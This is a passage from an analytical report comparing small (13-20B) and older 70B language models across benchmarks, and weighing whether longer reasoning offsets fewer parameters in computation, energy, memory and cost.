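*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or can see. The benchmark has 8,513 items of 46 types in Chinese and English, most of them adapted from psychological tests. The models answered each question five times, with its four options in different orders, and had to answer without reasoning first.

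Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral has about six times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 7B and came out nine months earlier, which implies that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every three and a half months. The reduction is much smaller when counting active parameters, because Mixtral uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

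The same Qwen2.5 7B scored below Qwen2.5 72B. Whenever Tong and colleagues compared models of the same family and period, the larger ones did better. Llama 2 13B is the only open-weight model in the study with 13 to 20 billion parameters, so the study has no modern model of that size to compare with the 72B.

Some of the tasks were too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between models. On established types of question, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

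### Long documents

For tasks involving long documents, training on long inputs seems to matter more than model size. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, ranging from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some questions can be answered from a single passage, while others require evidence from throughout the document.

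Chen and colleagues ranked the models by overall score, divided them into three tiers and chose five from each to set the difficulty levels. Two 8B models, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, were in the lowest tier together with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen3-30B-A3B was in the middle tier, above both of the large older models. Each tier covers a wide range of scores, so the 8B models may still have scored well below Qwen2.5 72B.

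The older 70B models were at a disadvantage on long documents. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) lists a maximum input of 131,072 tokens for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about a million for a long-input version of Qwen2.5 14B. A sixth of the questions in *LongBench Pro* come with documents of around 256,000 tokens, too long for either 70B model to accept in full. A newer 70B model trained on longer inputs would not have this problem and would be harder to match.

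Developers can also neglect this ability in a small model, as MiniCPM5-2B's weak results with very long inputs suggest.

### Languages other than English

The medical reports allow a rough check of whether size matters more outside English. On soft-tissue tumours, Mistral Small 3.1 24B scored highest on the English reports (0.76), but DeepSeek R1, with 685 billion parameters, scored highest on the Dutch ones (0.70). DeepSeek R1 also led on the Czech reports, although there were only 80 of them. However, Mistral Small led on Dutch melanoma reports and Gemma 3 27B led on Dutch liver tumour reports, so Spaanderman and colleagues' results don't show a consistent advantage for large models in Dutch.

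Results for Chinese are mixed too. Tong and colleagues found only a marginal difference between Chinese and English in social reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that most models handled long documents better in one of the two languages than in the other, though the gap was smaller in stronger models.

All of these languages have plenty of text online. None of the studies covers a language with little online text, where a small model is likely to have more trouble. Like rare facts, many of the words and constructions in such a language seldom appear in the training text.

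### Long agentic work

In agentic work, each step depends on the ones before it, so small differences in reliability can grow. Suppose a task takes 70 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 49% of such tasks, and one at 98% will finish 24%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but two models that look equal on short problems may still perform very differently on long ones.

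*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tested ten models on weight-space programming, an unfamiliar kind of long task in which an agent changes another model by editing its parameters directly, without the usual training. The agent receives a model with 0.36 to 1.7 billion parameters and can run it only a limited number of times. In "read" tasks, the agent must work out how someone made or altered the model. In "edit" tasks, it must make a specific change to the model's behaviour, and in "skill" tasks, it must make the model better at something, such as writing database queries. A score of 0 means no improvement on a baseline, and 100 is perfect.

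| Agent | Open weights | Overall | Read | Edit | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 51.0 | 74.1 | 65.2 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 37.6 | 53.0 | 51.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 8.9 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Yes | 7.5 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 6.8 | 16.5 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Yes | 4.5 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 4.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

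Qwen3.8 27B's score was about a seventh of the leader's, even though it wrote 234,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Its runs also cost more ($0.83 against $0.61). Moreira and Lumburovska found that the open models made many edits, few of which worked.

This gap can't be attributed to size. The 27B did at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters, and matched the smallest closed models. The leading models also differ from the 27B in their training and in the software they ran through. The benchmark shows that a small open model with excellent scores on familiar tests can do very badly on a task its developers probably never trained it for. It doesn't include any 13–20B or 70B models.

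Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a smaller check on more ordinary agentic work. On 165 questions for a general assistant with tools, Qwen3-30B solved 8.6% and Qwen3-235B solved 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 80 command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 30.4% and the far larger Kimi K2.5 solved 29.1%. Total size made little visible difference in either pair, but again none of the models had 13 to 20 billion parameters.

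### Which kinds of task small models have matched

The table compares 13–20B models with the older 70B models. "Untested" means that none of the studies above makes a comparison close enough to judge.

| Kind of task | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics | Matched | A 14B reasoning model beat Llama 3.1 70B by 26 points on MATH |
| Short coding problems | Partly matched | Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 2 70B but trailed Llama 3.1 70B |
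| Everyday chat | Matched, on indirect evidence | gpt-oss-20b won or tied 77% of comparisons with Qwen3-235B |
| Extraction from specialist texts | Matched, judging by nearby sizes | Models of 8B to 27B equalled models of 49B to 109B |
| Classification in ontologies | Untested | A dense 27B beat a sparse 122B at term typing and lost at taxonomy |
| Social reasoning | Partly matched | Qwen2.5 7B passed Mixtral 8x7B but not Qwen2.5 72B |
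| Long documents | Partly matched | Two 8B models shared a tier with Qwen2.5 72B |
| Dutch, Czech and Chinese | Partly matched | The best model was sometimes a 24B or 27B and sometimes a 685B |
| Languages with little text online | Untested | None |
| Long agentic work | Untested | Qwen3.8 27B scored 7.5 and the leading closed model 51.0 |
| Recall of rare facts | Not matched | Typical models of this size score well below Llama 3.3 70B |

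Small models do best when the prompt contains the information they need, such as a medical report, or when developers can produce large amounts of similar practice material, as they can for mathematics. They do worse when they have to recall knowledge from memory or choose between plausible candidates that the prompt doesn't settle. The weight-programming results suggest that small open models also do poorly on unfamiliar tasks, as do much larger models.

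Smaller models may match 70B models on some tasks only because those tasks are easy. Chat, medical extraction and the established tests of social reasoning all leave a strong model little room to do better than a good one. Someone who needs only those tasks would gain nothing from a 70B model, but for a forecast, parity on them is weak evidence of parity on harder tasks.

Small models can reach parity on more kinds of task through training on them. Developers can generate exercises in tool use and command-line work and check the results automatically, much as they did for mathematics, so ordinary agentic work is a plausible next candidate for parity. Preparing a small model this way is harder for tasks that nobody has anticipated.

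## Does longer reasoning make up for fewer parameters?

Many small models that match larger ones generate thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. For instance, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B beat Llama 3.1 70B on MATH by reasoning at length. A 15B model that does this still needs much less memory than a 70B model, but it may not save any computation, time or energy.

### How writing adds computation

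A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it produces the next token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reviews experiments on this limit. In one, a two-step inference took at least two or three layers. In another, a model computed some intermediate results of a five-step problem but ran out of layers before it reached the answer.

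Thinking tokens let a model work through more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there. Small models usually have fewer layers (Llama 2 13B has 40 and Llama 2 70B has 80), so they are likely to run out of steps sooner when they can't write down intermediate results. This puts them at a disadvantage when they must answer immediately, as in autocomplete or a voice assistant.

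Longer reasoning can raise a model's scores by a large amount. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Qwen3 4B scores 41.7 on graduate-level science questions with thinking off and 55.9 with it on. The first tokens help most. In Du, Kang and colleagues' *OckBench* (2025), a test of accuracy and answer length, GPT-5.5 scored 26% when it wrote 260 tokens per answer, 75% with 1,600, 86% with 4,700 and 90% with 13,300.

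The number of parameters stayed the same in both examples, so the higher scores do not mean that the model became more capable per parameter. A 15B model that matches a 70B model only by thinking ten times as long substitutes computation for parameters.

### What an answer costs

The computation per answer is about 2 × active parameters × tokens. A dense 15B model therefore uses more computation than a dense 70B model when it writes more than 4.7 times as many tokens. The threshold is 3.5 times for a 20B model and 5.4 times for a 13B model.

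Artificial Analysis reports how many tokens each model writes per task in its Intelligence Index. The last column below shows how many tokens a dense 70B model could write with the same computation.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per task | Operations per task | Equivalent for a dense 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 2.8B | 84,000 | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,300 tokens |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B, counting each layer once | 4.2B | 121,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7,200 tokens |
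| Nanbeige4.3-3B, if its layers run twice | 7.2B | 121,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 12,400 tokens |
| Hypothetical dense 15B | 15B | 84,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18,000 tokens |

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B takes little computation to run despite its long answers, because it uses so few parameters per token. A dense 15B model that wrote as much would need over five times the computation. That is more than a dense 70B model would need for an answer of under 18,000 tokens, and as much as the current 70B model, which has 9 billion active parameters, would need for one of 140,000 tokens.

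Nanbeige4.3-3B has a second row that accounts for its looped design, assuming two passes through the layers. Another looped model, Ouro-2.6B, makes four passes and needs 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3 4B, according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026). Looping has much the same effect as thinking tokens. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models reason better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but typically know less than ordinary models that use the same computation.

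A model that writes more tokens than its predecessor may also differ in other ways. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that this model scored 31 on the index, 18 points more than its predecessor, while writing about 150,000 tokens per task instead of 37,000. The cost per task rose from $0.20 to $1.18. But Thinking Machines had trained a new model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning and how much from better training. Inkling 2 Small also has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, so its score is weak evidence of what four times the tokens would do for a 15B model.

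### The cost of rereading

The simple rule leaves out attention. For every new token, a model rereads its cache of intermediate results, which grows as the answer gets longer. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, included this cost. For a short prompt and a long answer, their formula is approximately

C ≈ 2PL + (r + I)DL²

P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of tokens written, and D is the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on how the attention heads share the cache, and I is the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed. The first term is the simple rule, and the second grows with the square of the answer's length. On a busy server, the second term was at least ten times the first for answers of more than 4,096 tokens.

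This hurts small models because their caches are large for their size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters enlarges the cache by only 18%. If that pattern continued to 70B, a 15B model's cache would be about 70% as large as a 70B model's. When the second term dominates, the 15B model could then generate only about 1.2 times as many tokens as the 70B model with the same resources, rather than 4.7 times as many. With the faster cache growth of the Qwen2.5 family (46% per doubling), the limit would be about 1.5 times.

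These lower limits apply to servers that handle many requests together, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. On a laptop with one user, reading the parameters takes most of the time unless the answer is very long, so 4.7 is the better guide. Designs that read only part of the cache also reduce the penalty. In one of Sadhukhan and colleagues' tests, such a design reached the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources.

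Direct measurements confirm that token counts are an imperfect guide to energy use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 open models on seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by tokens written, rather than by energy used, put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. In very long answers, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first.

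Yang and Armour also ran 44 model set-ups with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the score by a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Eight of the 44 scored lower with thinking on, partly because they hit the length limit before finishing their answers. In four longer runs, raising the limit above 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and used up to 6.1 times the energy.

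Reasoning may increase energy use by a larger factor in small models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a 4B reasoning model used 14.3 times as much energy as a non-reasoning model of similar size. The ratio was 3.7 at about 30 billion parameters and 1.7 at about 670 billion. The models in each pair came from different developers, though, so size may not explain all of the difference.

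### Which size wins at equal computation?

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) is the most careful test. A large teacher model answered each prompt twice, once with its reasoning written out and once without. The team then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, so only the format of the answers differed.

On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning model scored 55.4 and the plain 14B model scored 53.6. The 14B is 4.7 times as large, the same ratio as 70B to 15B. But reasoning made answers to open-ended questions about seven times as long, so the 3B probably used around 1.5 times as much computation as the 14B. On general multiple-choice questions, the 3B wrote 10 to 15 times as much but scored 75.6 to the 14B's 82.3. Across the 18 benchmarks, a larger plain model usually performed better for the same computation.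 Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for small models. In a comparison of 19 open models on five mathematics and science tests, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched those with 30 billion or more while using less computation. The models came already trained from several developers, so some of the small ones may have had better training than the large ones they matched. The study is therefore a good guide for choosing a model, but Boizard's is better evidence of what thinking itself contributes.

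In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), a model writes several translations rather than thinking for longer, and software picks the best. With eight attempts, a 14B model roughly equalled a 72B model with one. It needed about a fifth of the memory for its parameters but 1.6 times the computation. In general, the larger models gave better translations for the same computation.

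Small models often use more tokens than they need. On OckBench, Qwen3.5 9B wrote 116,000 tokens per answer and scored 21.5%, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote 26,000 and scored 67.5%. By the simple rule, the 9B used 2.3 times as much computation. At the prices Du and colleagues list, a correct answer cost about 8 cents from the 9B and 9 cents from the 397B. The benchmark exaggerates such gaps because Du's team picked the questions on which the models' answers differed most in length.

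Verbosity depends on training as well as size. *ThinkBrake* (2025) found that larger models tend to reason more briefly, but Qwen3-Next-80B wrote much more than Qwen3 32B. Du and colleagues shortened a 7B model's answers from 41,000 to 24,000 tokens by penalising length in training, and its accuracy rose slightly. A 15B model in 2028 could therefore need far fewer tokens than today's small models.

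Two further results suggest that 13–20B models can use extra tokens well. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, in the Qwen3 family, a larger model was the better use of extra computation up to about 14 billion parameters, and longer reasoning was better above that. Their largest model had 32 billion, so they did not test a 70B. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) added together the computation for training and answering. It found that if developers expect a model to make many attempts at each problem, the best use of the total is a small model trained on far more text than usual. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the finding suits tasks with an automatic check, such as code with tests.

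### When the 70B thinks too

Comparing a small model that uses reasoning with a large one that doesn't is unfair, because the large one can use it too. We can use Boizard and colleagues' scores to see what happens to the gap when both models use reasoning.

| Task | 3B behind 14B, plain | 3B behind 14B, both thinking | 7B behind 14B, plain | 7B behind 14B, both thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 13.9 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
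| General, multiple choice | 10.3 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 13.7 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 15.9 | 20.0 | 12.3 | 5.2 |

Thinking widened the 3B's gap on three of the four kinds of task, but it narrowed the 7B's gap on two and barely changed it on another. Very small models seem unable to use long reasoning well. A 15B model is well above that level, so thinking might shrink its gap to a 70B, although the study has no model that large.

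The gap between small and large models closes most easily on tasks that both can nearly solve, because the larger model soon has no room left to improve. Prucs and colleagues found that extra computation stopped helping early on school and standard competition mathematics, and much later on AIME and graduate-level science. Even on those harder tasks the gains eventually leveled off, so longer reasoning did not let a model solve problems far beyond its ability. Nearly all the models also used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

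Longer thinking helps least with recalling facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models without search, including Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b, and found that longer thinking did not consistently make most of them more accurate. They argue that thinking longer cannot supply a fact the model never stored in its parameters.

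Longer reasoning can even increase errors. On SimpleQA, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort increased its share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one example, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. So longer reasoning will not close the gap in rare-fact recall that Li measured.

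### Who would accept the slower answer?

Someone who wants to keep medical or legal documents on their own laptop may not mind waiting for an answer. At the speeds a top laptop of late 2024 could reach, a dense 15B would take about half an hour to write 84,000 tokens, and a dense 70B would take over two hours. The 70B would finish first only if it needed fewer than about 18,000 tokens. If the user's laptop cannot hold a 70B, the 15B is the better choice even though it is slow.

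But long reasoning uses up some of the memory saving. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) lists 9.3 GB for Qwen3 14B in 4-bit form and another 4.6 GB for the cache after 30,000 tokens. At that rate, 84,000 tokens held at once would need 12.8 GB of cache, bringing the total to 22 GB, too much for a 16 GB laptop. Clearing old text along the way can avoid this in tasks with many steps. Kim's team also found that 4-bit rounding makes models worse at mathematics. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B at 8 bits beat Qwen3 14B at 4 bits, which takes up about the same memory.

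For a company that pays for each answer, a large model that thinks briefly can be cheaper than a smaller one that thinks at length. Thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). A 15B model that needs five times the tokens to match a 70B's score does not match it on cost. The company can also save money and energy by serving many users at once. Yang and Armour found that a server with eight H100 chips used 6.6 times as much energy per token, on average, when it handled one request at a time as when it handled many together.
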